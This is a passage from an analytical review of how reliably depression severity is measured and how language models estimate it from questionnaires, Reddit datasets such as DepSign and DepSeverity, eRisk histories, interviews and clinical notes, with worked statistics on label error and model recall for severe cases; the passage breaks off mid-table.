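Small errors matter most when someone's score lies close to the edge of a band. Take a person whose true PHQ-9 score is 22, meaning the average they would get if they could fill in the form many times without changing or remembering their answers. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a single recorded score and the true one:

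SD × √(1 − reliability)

Here SD is the standard deviation of scores in the group, and reliability is the share of score variation that reflects real differences between people. If the SD is 6.4 and the reliability is 0.84, the standard error is 6.4 × 0.4, or about 2.6 points. Both values are plausible. The SD was 5.4 in Haddad and colleagues' study and 5.5 in Zimmerman's second study, and the pooled test–retest reliability in the previous section was 0.82.

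Scores are whole numbers, so this person scores below the severe band if the error is −2.5 points or lower. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of that is 16%.

| True score | Chance of a recorded score of 20 or more |
|---|---|
| 17 | 16% |
| 18 | 28% |
| 19 | 42% |
| 20 | 58% |
| 21 | 72% |
| 22 | 84% |
| 24 | 96% |

PHQ-9 bands are only five points wide, so even people whose true score is in the middle of a band often score outside it. Someone with a true score of 17, the centre of the moderately severe band, has a one-in-three chance of scoring outside that band, and is equally likely to score above it or below it.

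Across a whole group, the errors move more people into the severe band than out of it, because more people have true scores just below the boundary than just above it. If true scores follow a bell curve with an average of 12, about 10% of people have a true score in the severe band, but about 12% get a recorded score there. In this example, only about 65% of the people labelled severe have a true score in the severe band.

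A model that always identified the true band would therefore have a recall of only 65% for severe depression. If the group's average were 16, as it was among Ash's users, recall would be 78%, compared with the 40% achieved by Slingshot's model.

### How unreliable labels limit measured accuracy

The same errors put a ceiling on any model's correlation with the label. Let X be the recorded score, T the true score, e the error and f the model's estimate, so that X = T + e. If the error is unrelated to the true score and to the model's estimate, the covariance of f with X is the same as its covariance with T. The correlation between the estimate and the recorded score is then

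r(f, X) = Cov(f, T) / (SD(f) × SD(X)) = r(f, T) × SD(T) / SD(X)

Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, so the last fraction is its square root:

r(f, X) = r(f, T) × √reliability

Since r(f, T) can't exceed 1, a model's correlation with questionnaire scores can't exceed √reliability, the figure used earlier for Ash's users. At a reliability of 0.84, that limit is 0.92, and even a perfect model would have a mean absolute error of about 2 points, all of it from the questionnaire. Compared with that minimum, the errors of 3 to 4 points in current studies look somewhat better than they do compared with zero.

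The ceiling on a model's performance is much lower if researchers train it on one label and test it on another. A model that reproduced PHQ-9 scores perfectly would have had a correlation of only 0.61 with the Hamilton ratings in Zimmerman's first study. All of those patients had major depression, so the correlation would probably be higher in a group that also included healthy people. A correlation of 0.6 with a clinician's rating isn't necessarily a poor result for a model, since a well-established questionnaire may do no better.

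Unreliable labels also make sensitivity appear to rise less steeply with severity. As noted for Ash's users, some very high scores come from unusually bad days. If μ is the group's average, people with a recorded score of y have an average true score of

μ + 0.84 × (y − μ)

In a group that averages 12, people with a recorded score of 22 have an average true score of 20.4, and those with a recorded 7 have an average true score of 7.8. The stronger of the two detectors in the earlier threshold model flags 93% of people whose true score is 22, but it would flag about 88% of those whose recorded score is 22. It flags 23% of people with a true score of 7, but about 28% of those with a recorded 7. The detection rate therefore rises less with recorded severity than with true severity, which could hide a real trend in a small study.

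These calculations assume that errors in the label and errors in the model's output are unrelated. They may be related if someone fills in the questionnaire and gives the interview on the same bad day, or plays down their symptoms in both. The model's output would then contain the same error as the questionnaire, and the agreement would be counted as accuracy. A correlation near or above the ceiling can be a sign of this.

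### Why datasets contain few severe cases

Severe depression is uncommon outside specialist services. Haddad and colleagues used a structured interview and found it in 11 of 730 patients, or one in 66. At that rate, a study would need about 9,200 interviews to find the 138 severe cases in the earlier sample-size example.

Good study design can make the shortage of severe cases worse. Haddad and colleagues excluded people if a doctor had already recognised their depression, because a screening tool is meant to find unrecognised cases. This reduced the number of severe cases from 17 to 11.

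Some researchers exclude severely depressed people to protect them. Psychiatrists had diagnosed depression in 49 candidates for Jin and colleagues' study, but the researchers didn't invite the 12 with severe depression because they considered it unethical to try an unproven tool on people who were so ill. The depressed people who remained had a median PHQ-9 score of only 6. The tool's AUC of 0.95 therefore provides no evidence about severe depression, even though its developers tested it in a clinical service. Researchers could avoid this problem by running a model on recordings of ordinary assessments after clinicians have made their decisions, so that nobody's care depends on it.

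Severely depressed people may also be more likely to give up partway through a long questionnaire, since fatigue and poor concentration are symptoms of depression. If researchers then discard incomplete forms, they lose some of the people they most need. Jin and colleagues lost 24% of both the depressed people they invited (9 of 37) and the others (28 of 115). But none of the 37 had severe depression, so dropout could still be a problem in that group.

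Privacy makes it hard to pool the severe cases that do exist. An interview with a severely ill person may cover a suicide attempt, abuse or a family conflict, and the speaker can still be recognisable without names. Hospitals therefore have good reasons not to publish these interviews, so several teams may each have a few dozen severe cases that no one can combine.

### Ways to get better labels

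Repeating a measurement is the most direct way to make a label more reliable. If one measurement has reliability ρ, the average of k measurements with unrelated errors has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Averaging two PHQ-9 questionnaires, each with a reliability of 0.84, raises the reliability to 0.91. The standard error falls from 2.6 points to 1.8, and a person with a true score of 22 has about a one-in-twelve chance of an average below the severe band. The second questionnaire is hard to time, because people may remember their answers after a day and their depression may have changed after a month.

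Using several clinicians also raises reliability, but from a much lower starting point. If one clinician's reliability is taken as the kappa of 0.28 from the DSM-5 trials, the formula gives 0.70 for six clinicians. Six separate interviews would be too expensive for most studies and unkind to a severely ill person. Several clinicians could instead rate one recording, which costs much less and evens out differences in their judgement, but can't correct for anything the patient left out that day. High agreement between these raters can therefore give too much confidence in the label.

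Scoring each symptom separately gives clinicians less room to disagree. Zimmerman and colleagues report a reliability of 0.97 for their team's Hamilton ratings. Separate scores also let researchers examine suicidal thoughts on their own, check which symptoms a model misjudges, and recalculate the total if the severity bands change. The drawbacks are the cost of trained raters and the need to choose a scale, which can leave out something important even when raters agree almost perfectly on the symptoms it lists.

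None of this increases the number of severe cases, so researchers also need to select extra people by questionnaire, as in the sampling design described earlier. They should use a later measurement as the label. In a group with an average score of 12, people selected for a score of 24 would average about 22 the second time, even if their condition had not changed. Using the first score as the label would therefore overstate how ill most of them were, and a model that rated them correctly would appear to underestimate severe depression.

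A practical compromise is to have one trained clinician score each symptom for every patient, and a second clinician independently interview a random sample of patients from each severity band. The second set of ratings shows how reliable the labels are. It also lets researchers compare the model's errors with those of another clinician who met the same patients, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement.

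## Severity labels given to social media posts

The people who label social media posts for depression research have usually never met the writer. A labeller reads about a hundred words and chooses a label such as "moderate" or "severe", without being able to ask how long the writer has slept badly or whether they still go to work. The label describes how depressed the text sounds, and the writer may be much more or much less ill than that. For example, someone may vent after a terrible evening and feel fine by the weekend, while someone with severe depression may post two flat lines about a video game.

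Researchers often use these labels because posts are public and plentiful. *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (2025), a survey of 310 papers, lists DepSign and eRisk among the most used collections. Readers labelled single posts in DepSign and in a smaller dataset, DepSeverity. In the eRisk tasks, which are part of a yearly research competition, the people who wrote the posts filled in the BDI-II themselves.

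| | DepSeverity | DepSign | eRisk 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has a label | One post | One post | One user's whole posting history |
| Who chose the label | Annotators | Two domain experts | The user, by answering the BDI-II |
| Size | 3,553 posts | 16,632 posts | 80 users |
| Labels | Minimum, mild, moderate, severe | Not depressed, moderate, severe | Minimal, mild, moderate, severe |
| Share labelled severe | About 8% | 9% | 43% |

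### What "severe" means in DepSign

*Data set creation and empirical analysis for detecting signs of depression* (Kayalvizhi and Thenmozhi, 2022) describes DepSign, a data set of posts from Reddit communities about depression, anxiety, stress, loneliness and mental health. Two experts used written rules to label the posts "severe", "moderate" or "not depressed". A post was severe if it expressed more than one disorder or described past suicide attempts. It was moderate if the writer's mood went up and down or the writer still had hope. It was not depressed if it was about a passing feeling, asked about medication or sought help for a friend.

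These rules bear little relation to clinical severity, which is the number and intensity of symptoms and the loss of function. Someone who attempted suicide ten years ago, recovered and now writes about it would be labeled "severe".

The labels on the published examples don't seem to match how urgently each writer needs help. The post labeled severe is by a 22-year-old who took antidepressants four years earlier. She has been feeling low lately, makes mistakes, wants to sleep a lot and is afraid of getting worse. In a post labeled moderate, the writer feels too tired to go on but also too tired to end it, and doubts that anyone would care. A triage nurse would probably want to call this writer before the 22-year-old. The post labeled "not depressed" is by someone who mentions their own depression and says they are starting to lose all hope.

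The two experts agreed on 16,632 of the 20,088 posts they read (83%), with a kappa of 0.686, which is good agreement by the usual standards. This suggests that they applied the grading rule consistently, but it doesn't show that the rule measures depression. Kayalvizhi and Thenmozhi kept only the posts on which the experts agreed. The discarded posts were presumably the hardest to grade, so a model's results on DepSign probably look better than they would on a fresh sample from the same communities.

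### A stress dataset with depression labels

*Early identification of depression severity levels on Reddit using ordinal classification* (Naseem, Dunn and colleagues, 2022) introduced DepSeverity, a dataset with one post per user. Its four severity levels are based on Beck's inventory and an existing scheme for annotating depressive symptoms. This seems closer to clinical practice than DepSign's rules, but the detailed annotation documents aren't available, and a later study raises doubts about what the labels measure.

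In *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, Chen (2026) compared DepSeverity with Dreaddit, a dataset that other researchers built to study stress. After removing duplicates, Chen found all 3,530 remaining DepSeverity posts word for word in Dreaddit. They came from ten communities on subjects such as anxiety, post-traumatic stress, relationships, domestic violence, homelessness and food banks. None of the ten was about depression. Of the 706 posts that Chen set aside for testing, 56 were labelled "severe", but only three of those mentioned self-harm. Well over half of the 56 came from the anxiety and post-traumatic stress communities. The full DepSeverity dataset also contains two copies of one text, one labelled "minimum" and the other "severe".

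Chen also trained a simple classifier to predict the labels without the text, using only the community, Dreaddit's stress label and figures such as votes and comments. It reached a weighted kappa of 0.333, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. All three language models in the study scored lower when Chen showed them the post and asked for a rating. The comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on thousands of DepSeverity labels while the models were given none. Still, a model could do fairly well on this dataset by recognising stress and guessing which community a post came from.

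Chen then read a sample of about 100 posts from each dataset without seeing the labels or any model's output, and graded them with a rubric based on the BDI-II's bands and the nine DSM-5 symptoms. Chen found no depressive content in 13 of the 25 posts labelled severe in the DepSeverity sample. Chen's weighted kappa with the DepSeverity labels was 0.199, compared with 0.485 for the best model result on the same posts. On DepSign, Chen's kappa was 0.416 and the models did about equally well.

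This check relied on only one reader, Chen, who also designed the study and wrote the rubric. Chen has worked with clinicians for more than five years but isn't one. The check also covered only 25 severe posts, so the 95% interval for the share without depressive content runs from 33% to 70%. Chen considers three explanations: mistakes in the labels, a mismatch between the two sets of criteria, or models that reproduce quirks of the annotation process. Random mistakes seem the least likely to be the full explanation, because they would also have lowered the models' agreement. The original annotators may have been grading general distress, which a model asked about depression might also detect.

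DepSign passed the same test much better, so Chen's rubric can recover labels when they have some relation to depressive symptoms.

### Models that rate posts too high

Chen used both datasets to compare three ways of rating a post with a language model. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

- **Direct rating.** The model replies with one word, the severity label.
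- **Reasoning first.** The model discusses which symptoms are evident and how strongly, then gives a label.
- **Counting.** The model marks each of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms as present, absent or unclear, and quotes the words behind every "present". It never gives a severity label. A rule turns the number of symptoms into one.

Chen set the counting rule's thresholds in two ways. The fixed version needs no labelled posts. It labels a post severe if it shows five or more symptoms, because DSM-5 requires five for a diagnosis, and gives the lowest label to a post with none. Posts with one to four symptoms are moderate on DepSign, while on DepSeverity one or two symptoms are mild and three or four are moderate. For the fitted version, Chen searched for the thresholds that gave the highest weighted kappa on 600 labelled posts. The table shows each method's weighted kappa, followed by the number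 of severe posts it gave a lower label. The counting column uses the fitted thresholds.

| | Direct rating | Reasoning first | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DepSeverity (56 severe posts)** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.299, missed 33 | 0.462, missed 41 | 0.499, missed 49 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.219, missed 16 | 0.504, missed 42 | 0.526, missed 49 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.288, missed 29 | 0.340, missed 34 | 0.489, missed 43 |
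| **DepSign (50 severe posts)** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.151, missed 17 | 0.220, missed 19 | 0.192, missed 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.109, missed 9 | 0.228, missed 16 | 0.203, missed 49 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.162, missed 13 | 0.112, missed 10 | 0.264, missed 48 |

When Chen asked for a direct rating, the models rated 47–77% of posts above their label. The two large models overrated far fewer posts when they reasoned first, 18–24% on DepSeverity and 54% on DepSign. Reasoning first didn't help Qwen, which still overrated 45% of DepSeverity posts and 77% of DepSign posts. Chen had switched off the models' built-in reasoning so that they would not reason before giving direct ratings. The models may overrate fewer posts with it switched on.

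Under direct rating, Qwen missed few severe DepSign posts largely because it labelled most posts severe. It caught 37 of the 50 severe posts, but it called 444 of the 706 posts severe, and a random selection of 444 would include about 31 severe ones. Applying the fixed counting rule to Qwen's symptom counts labelled only 38 posts severe, three of them correctly. A random selection of 38 would include between two and three severe posts on average. Both methods were barely better than chance at finding severe posts, and they differed mainly in how often they used the label.

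Models do much better when they only have to decide whether a post is depressive. In *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, GPT-5.5, used without further training, struggled with four severity levels but got about 97% of yes/no answers right. However, the non-depressed posts came from two general Reddit forums where people tell stories about their arguments and blunders. A model could separate those from mental health posts largely by topic, so the test is close to the comparison between hospital patients and healthy volunteers that makes other detectors look so accurate.

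### Does counting improve the ratings?

Counting symptoms is attractive because a clinician can check the count. Nearly all the quotes that the two large models gave as evidence appeared word for word in the post. Counting also produced more stable labels. When Chen repeated identical runs on DepSeverity, DeepSeek changed 29 of 706 labels with counting, compared with 132 when it reasoned first.

The counting method's higher kappa on DepSeverity is harder to credit to counting itself, because its thresholds were fitted using 600 labelled posts, while the other two methods used none. With the fixed rule instead of fitted thresholds, DeepSeek's kappa fell from 0.526 to 0.423 and Claude's from 0.499 to 0.395, each lower than the same model achieved by reasoning first. Chen concludes that the labels contributed more than the counting to the apparent gain, and that a system tuned on labels shouldn't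 be compared with an untuned prompt.

Qwen was a partial exception, because on DepSign counting symptoms worked better than having it reason about severity, even with the fixed rule. Counting did better because the rule required five symptoms for a severe rating, which kept Qwen from rating most posts severe. When Chen used the same 600 labels to correct the ratings Qwen gave after reasoning, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

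### Why counting loses severe posts

On DepSign, DeepSeek's kappa rose from 0.109 with direct rating to 0.203 with counting, but it missed 49 of the 50 severe posts, up from 9. Across both datasets and all three models, missed severe posts increased in 11 of the 12 switches from direct rating to reasoning or from reasoning to counting.

The main reason is that people don't go through a symptom list when they post. A clinician with a questionnaire asks about all nine symptoms, but the models found an average of about two in a DepSign post and fewer than one in a DepSeverity post. They almost never found evidence that a symptom was absent, and marked nearly all the others "unclear". The rule counts unclear symptoms as absent, so a desperate post that mentions only wanting to die scores one out of nine.

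Counting symptoms also ignores their intensity, since a slightly restless night and a week without sleep both add one to the count. In DepSign, the experts could label a post severe because it mentioned a past suicide attempt or a second disorder. Neither is on the PHQ-9's list of current symptoms, so even a perfect count would fail to identify some of those posts as severe.

Chen also tested whether the symptom list itself caused the misses. The models went through the nine symptoms one line at a time, as in counting, but then chose the severity label themselves. They missed 13 to 19 of the 50 severe DepSign posts, about as many as with ordinary reasoning. When Chen applied the fixed counting rule to the same lines, the misses rose to between 37 and 44, so the counting rule caused the increase.

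With the BDI-II's 21 symptoms instead of nine and the same threshold of five, DeepSeek missed 30 severe DepSign posts, down from 42, and Claude missed 26, also down from 42. This is partly because a threshold of five is easier to reach with 21 symptoms than with nine. Both models still missed more severe posts than when they reasoned first.

Fitting the thresholds increased the number of severe posts that DeepSeek missed on DepSign from 42 to 49, because the search raised the threshold for "severe" from five symptoms to six. The search chose thresholds only to maximize kappa, and using the label "severe" at all does little to raise kappa.

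Of the 706 DepSign test posts, 472 are moderate and only 50 are severe. When DeepSeek switched from direct rating to counting, it labeled about 350 more moderate posts correctly and 40 more severe posts incorrectly. Weighted kappa penalizes calling a severe post moderate no more than calling a moderate post severe, because both labels are one step off, so the 350 corrections easily outweigh the 40 new errors.

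In another test, Chen used the 600 labelled posts to find the best way of relabelling each model's answers, so that every method had the same help. For DeepSeek's reasoning on DepSign, the best relabelling changed every "severe" to "moderate". This raised its kappa from 0.228 to 0.262, the highest that DeepSeek reached on that dataset with any method, but meant that it missed all 50 severe posts. Choosing between these systems by kappa would therefore mean choosing one that never labels a post "severe".

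The symptoms a model lists can be combined in a way that misses fewer severe posts. Chen also trained a small classifier on the nine symptom marks for DepSeverity, giving rare labels more weight during training. It missed between 14 and 26 of the 56 severe posts, compared with 43 to 49 for the fitted count, but its kappa was lower. Chen recommends reporting recall for every class, or the expected cost of errors when some errors matter more than others.

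### Estimating the author's own score

The eRisk labels come from users' own answers to the BDI-II, and the organisers collected each user's posting history right after the questionnaire was filled in (Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues, 2021, *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2021*). Competing systems tried to predict the user's 21 answers from that history. The 2019, 2020 and 2021 collections together have 170 users, 61 of them in the severe band, a much larger share than in most of the interview datasets.

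The best system in 2021 put 33 of the 80 users (41%) in the right severity band, one fewer than if it had labelled every user severe. Scores on the competition's other measures were higher, even with large errors. The same system scored 83.6% for how close its totals were to the users' own, which means an average error of about 10 points on the 63-point scale, roughly the width of the mild or moderate band. Another measure gives credit for individual answers that are close to the user's. The best score on it was 73.2%, and answering "1" to every question would have scored 72.9%.

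Those systems are five years old, but newer models haven't done much better. In *Words Are the Voice of the Mind*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise each user's habits and style of expression, then find up to 25 relevant posts for each BDI-II question. The model sorted these posts into direct and indirect evidence and chose an answer from 0 to 3. GPT-5.2 put 40% of the 2020 users in the right severity band, compared with 33% if every user had been labelled mild. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 52% of the 2021 users correctly. An older method that relied on hand-labelled posts had reached 50% for the 2020 users and 51% for the 2021 users.

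Even these comparisons are rough. The percentages that Xu and colleagues report for 2021 are consistent with a test set of about 70 users rather than 80. Xu and colleagues also say they used the standard BDI-II bands, which class a score of 12 as minimal, whereas the competition classes it as mild.

Xu and colleagues found that most of their models tended to answer 0 or 1, and they warn that the system may underestimate severe depression. They suspect that the data contain too many moderate cases. But the 2020 and 2021 collections both have more users with severe depression than with moderate depression (19 against 18, and 34 against 27), and the system wasn't trained on these users. A more likely cause is the one that made Chen's symptom counts too low. The total is a sum of 21 answers, and a symptom that the user never mentions usually adds little or nothing to it. This would also explain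 why large models can overrate the severity of single posts when they judge each post as a whole, yet underrate the severity of people's depression when they add up symptoms.

*From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (Manduru and Domeniconi, November 2026) measured how much users leave unmentioned. It used Gemma 3 27B to find passages in which users described their own symptoms, leaving out advice, quotations and stories about other people. In the 2021 collection, users had written nearly 400 posts each on average, but the method found evidence for only 64% of the answers it needed. Scoring the remaining answers as 0 put 20% of users in the right severity band. A simpler method, which gave the same model the posts most similar to each question whether or not they described a symptom, put 56% in the right band.

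Manduru and Domeniconi prefer to leave unmentioned symptoms blank, so that someone can ask the person about them. That is sensible for a clinic, but it means the system has no total score to sort people by.

They also found almost no correlation (0.02 to 0.03) between the number of passages a user wrote about a symptom and the user's own answer about its severity. When Gemma read all the passages, however, its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with their number, because it rated people as more ill when they repeated themselves. Giving it a few representative passages instead made more of its answers exactly right in all three collections.

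### From posts to patients

Researchers can use DepSeverity and DepSign to compare a model's severity ratings with human ratings, and to test whether a change of prompt makes the model's ratings too high or too low. Neither dataset can measure how many severely depressed people a model would find. If a model catches 41 of 50 severe DepSign posts, its label matches that of two readers on 41 posts, but how ill the writers were is unknown. The results still suggest problems to check for in clinical data, such as direct prompts producing ratings that are too high and systems missing severe cases when they add up symptoms. Adding up symptoms may well work better with interviews that cover every symptom.

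The eRisk collections are more informative about people, because each label comes from the user's own account of their symptoms. The labels still have the usual weaknesses of a questionnaire, and Manduru and Domeniconi stress that the scores aren't clinical diagnoses. The BDI-II covers the past two weeks, while a history of several hundred posts may go back much further, so a model can classify an old episode as a current one. The users also had to be active on social media and willing to share everything they had posted. Severely depressed people who have stopped writing to anyone are missing from all three datasets.

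Researchers could test at fairly low cost how well readers' labels match authors' depression severity. They could ask readers who hadn't seen the questionnaires to grade eRisk users' posts under DepSign's rules, then compare those grades with the users' BDI-II bands. If posts by severely depressed users rarely got the label "severe", training a model to match such readers more closely would do little to help it find those users.

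## Estimates from interviews, phone calls and clinical notes

People who post online leave out most of their symptoms. An interviewer can ask about them, but how much that adds depends on the interview. In *EVIDIAL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) judged whether interview transcripts from 343 people contained enough evidence to tell if each person had each of eight symptoms. The evidence was sufficient 74.1% of the time in PDCH, a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews with Hamilton scores, and 1.9% of the time in E-DAIC, where an animated interviewer also chats about everyday life.

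A statement had to be about the person and the period the scale covers, so "I had terrible insomnia in college" didn't count. A denial had to cover every part of a symptom. Language models made the judgements, and they matched the human consensus 76.5% of the time in a check of 120 judgements. The two collections also differ in language and scale, but the gap is far too wide for random mistakes in the judgements to explain. It suggests that an accuracy figure from one kind of interview may not apply to another.

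### Interviews that follow a rating scale

Kebe and colleagues used 541 inpatient interviews in which the interviewer asked about the MADRS items, so the text was about as favourable as text gets. Just under half of the interviews (268) had a total of 20 or more, where the moderate band starts. Scoring the ten items separately and adding them up cut GPT OSS 120B's average error from 6.80 to 3.78 points, a bigger gain than the one described earlier for Qwen 2.5 72B.

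Summing the items helps partly because some of their errors cancel. Qwen's average errors on the ten items add up to 7.4 points, which would be its average error on the total if it always erred in the same direction for a given patient. If the ten errors were unrelated and followed bell curves, the average error on the total would be the square root of the sum of the squared item averages, or about 2.4 points. Qwen's actual error is 3.80 points, so some errors cancel, but the model also seems to overrate or underrate certain patients' illness across items.

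The comparison wasn't quite even, because for each item the model got the relevant excerpt and a detailed description of the grades, but for the total it got the whole transcript and only an overview of the items. Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, ran a fairer test of two methods, giving Llama 3.1 70B the whole transcript for both. In one, they asked it 23 separate questions about symptoms, tone and distorted thinking, then used a regression to turn the answers into a PHQ-8 score. In the other, they asked a single question about overall severity. On 46 DAIC-WOZ interviews, the error was 2.91 points with the separate questions and 3.51 with the single question. On 86 newer interviews from E-DAIC, the errors were 2.86 and 3.87 points, respectively.

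Splitting the question therefore seems to help on its own, but how much is uncertain, because just rewording the prompt raised the error on the 46 interviews from 2.91 to 3.22.

Item scoring helped much less with the yes/no flag. When Kebe and colleagues used a total score of 20 as the cut-off for at least moderate depression, Qwen's F1 was 0.86 when it scored the total directly and 0.87 when its item scores were added up. The difference would matter little to a service that only needed this flag.

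Kebe and colleagues also found that severity was one of the factors that made errors larger. The error on an item rose with each standard deviation of severity on that item, measured on a logarithmic scale, by 0.12 to 0.13 points when they compared different patients and by 0.08 to 0.14 points when they compared interviews with the same patient. These increases are roughly 10–15% of the average item error, which was 0.87 points for standard models and 0.99 for reasoning models.

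Some of the increase probably comes from the task itself. A patient who is eating normally can say so in one sentence and get a 0, but telling a 4 from a 5 requires a judgement about intensity. The analysis doesn't give the direction of the errors or break them down by severity band, so it's unclear whether the models underrated the sickest patients. The analysis does show that severity estimates can become less accurate as depression gets worse, even if the flag for depression becomes more reliable.

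Some symptoms were also harder to estimate than others. Qwen's error was 0.50 for reduced appetite and 0.58 for suicidal thoughts, but 0.94 for apparent sadness, which a clinician rates partly from the patient's face and posture. The low error for suicidal thoughts is encouraging, but an interviewer had asked these patients about such thoughts.

In *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) got similar item errors (0.7 to 1.0) from a much smaller German model. They trained it on nine of the ten items, leaving out apparent sadness. Depending on the item, the model's ratings were within one point of the clinicians' 79–88% of the time but matched them exactly only 35–49% of the time. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 6, a program that always answered 3 would be within one point 43% of the time.

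The data make these results hard to apply to severe patients. Only 65 of the 126 interviews were real. Researchers wrote the other 61, partly with ChatGPT-4o, to supply scores that were rare among the patients, and used both real and written interviews for testing. The real interviews came from 44 people, 21 of whom were interviewed twice. The same person could appear in both the training and test data.

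### Right answers without evidence

DAIC-WOZ interviews cover depression less systematically, and models are far worse at sorting the people interviewed into severity bands than at detecting depression. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Depression Symptom Estimation*, by Merzougui, Dias and colleagues, tested several models on the DAIC-WOZ test set, which has fewer than 50 people. Zero-shot Gemini 2.0 Flash had an average F1 of 0.84 for deciding whether someone was depressed but only 0.31 across the five severity bands, and it put 43% of people in the right band. The best five-band F1 was 0.44, from Mistral 7B.

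Merzougui and colleagues also compared estimated and reported symptom scores within each severity band. Gemini's estimates were closer for people with moderate to severe symptoms than for people with few or none. Models may improve with severity, but a model that tends to rate everyone too high would produce the same pattern. The study also included very few severely depressed people.

In *EVIDIAL*, Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus on 87 combinations of a person and a symptom, and checked whether the transcript supported the models' correct answers. With a direct prompt, each model got 52 right, but about four in five of those answers lacked sufficient evidence. Requiring a supporting quote made little difference. Across all the models and prompts, 69.2% to 96.9% of correct answers were unsupported.

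Those shares are less serious than they first appear, because evidence was insufficient for 82.8% of all the person–symptom pairs in the two collections. Even answers that were right by luck would therefore usually lack support. The test does show that correctness was a poor guide to whether the transcript supported an answer.

Lee and colleagues estimated E-DAIC totals to within 2.86 points, even though the transcripts contain little firm evidence about individual symptoms. This was likely possible because symptoms occur together. A person who sounds hopeless throughout an interview probably sleeps badly too, even if no one mentions sleep. The model's input also included the interviewer's questions, which can reveal who has been in treatment. When Lee and colleagues asked the model about politics, music and food instead of depression, the error rose to 5.45 points, so the better result depended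 on content related to depression.

A model that infers symptoms from a general impression of the patient can be accurate on average and still be wrong about someone with an unusual combination of symptoms. A nurse also can't check such an inference against what the patient said. If the model reports severe insomnia but the patient never mentioned sleep, the nurse still has to ask about it.

In the *EVIDIAL* data, the average symptom score was 0.77 where evidence was absent, 0.91 where it was partial and 1.65 where it was sufficient. People could be giving clearer evidence about symptoms that trouble them more, which would help a model detect severe cases. The rise could instead reflect differences between PDCH and the other collection, because about nine in ten of the sufficient cases came from PDCH, which scored psychiatric patients on a different scale.

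### Notes written by a clinician

Clinical notes differ from interviews and phone calls as evidence because a professional has already questioned the patient, decided what mattered and often written down how ill the patient seemed. A model given a note containing "severe depressive episode, admit today" is summarizing the professional's conclusion rather than detecting depression in the patient's speech.

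In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 77 notes that psychiatrists at two Johns Hopkins hospitals wrote about patients with a primary diagnosis of major depression. Three other psychiatrists rated each note on the CGI-S, and GPT-4o rated it using a prompt based on the same scoring guide.

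| Comparison | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| One psychiatrist with another | 0.77–0.78 |
| GPT-4o with the psychiatrists' average | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the psychiatrists' average | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o with the average, notes under 1,007 words | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o with the average, longer notes | 0.92 |

GPT-4o's 0.85 agreement with the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings is about what we would expect from one more psychiatrist reading the same notes. It doesn't show that GPT-4o was better than the psychiatrists, because an average of three ratings is more reliable than one. If we treat their kappa of about 0.775 as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.91 for the average of three. A fourth psychiatrist of the same quality would then be expected to agree with that average at about √(0.775 × 0.91), or 0.84.

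That is a good result, but it measures how well the model reads notes. Neither the model nor the three raters met the patients, and Li and colleagues had no severity ratings from the time of the visit for comparison. If the original psychiatrist had missed how ill a patient was, the model and the raters would probably have missed it too.

The three psychiatrists gave the same rating to only 22 of the 77 notes, even though they had practised on 70 others. GPT-4o matched their average rating on 46 notes, rated 22 too high and nine too low. Only one of its ratings was off by two grades or more. Li and colleagues describe rounding the average up where necessary, which would raise the reference ratings, so GPT-4o's real tendency to overrate may be stronger.

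The researchers read through the disagreements to look for causes. The model often overrated severity when a note stressed one or two striking findings, mentioned anxiety or came from an inpatient ward. It typically underrated severity when a note described the patient's appearance and behaviour as unremarkable and mentioned symptoms only in passing, with phrases such as "low at times". The text doesn't give error rates for each CGI-S grade, so it is unclear whether the model was more accurate for severe patients.

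The model did clearly worse on short notes. Surprisingly, text copied from earlier notes did not clearly hurt its performance, even though it made up about four-fifths of the words in the typical note. Li and colleagues had told the model to focus on the patient's current state, which may have helped.

Depression severity is harder to estimate from family doctors' notes. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by McCoy, Castro and Perlis in which GPT-4o estimated severity from primary care notes with only modest success. They suggest that such notes contain too little about mental health. A doctor who deals with several other problems in one appointment may write only a line about mood, and a better model can't recover information missing from the note.

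In *A machine learning model using clinical notes to estimate PHQ-9 symptom severity*, Alves, Marci and colleagues also doubt that their system would transfer to primary care. They developed it with mental health prescribers' notes on 48,594 patients, and it had an AUC of 0.81. They expect notes and questionnaires to disagree somewhat because notes record the clinician's view and questionnaires record the patient's.

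*Clinical relevance of a machine learning model for automated analyses of depression* (2025), a conference abstract, compared PHQ-9 scores estimated from notes, and patients' own PHQ-9 scores, with physicians' judgements about whether the depression was resistant to treatment. The share of patients with treatment-resistant depression rose from 4.1% in the lowest band of estimated scores to 52.7% in the highest, compared with a rise from 8.9% to 36.5% across the bands of patients' own scores.

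The abstract presents this as support for the note-based score. But physicians judged the treatment resistance and psychiatrists wrote the notes, which made it easier for the estimates to track treatment resistance. A note may well record that two antidepressants have failed, which is very informative about treatment resistance but doesn't show how the patient has felt over the past two weeks.

### Phone calls and diaries

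Karlin and colleagues used insurer calls that no clinician had summarized. The voice component of their system learned from the raw sound, so it could in principle detect slow or flat speech that a transcript loses. The published results cover only voice and words combined, so they don't show how well the words alone would have done.

The researchers tuned the system on 1,336 calls and tested it on another 671. Ellipsis Health, which developed the system, ran the analysis but received the scores for the test calls only after submitting its estimates. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

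| PHQ-8 cut-off | People at or above it | AUC | Sensitivity and specificity | Share of flagged people at or above it |
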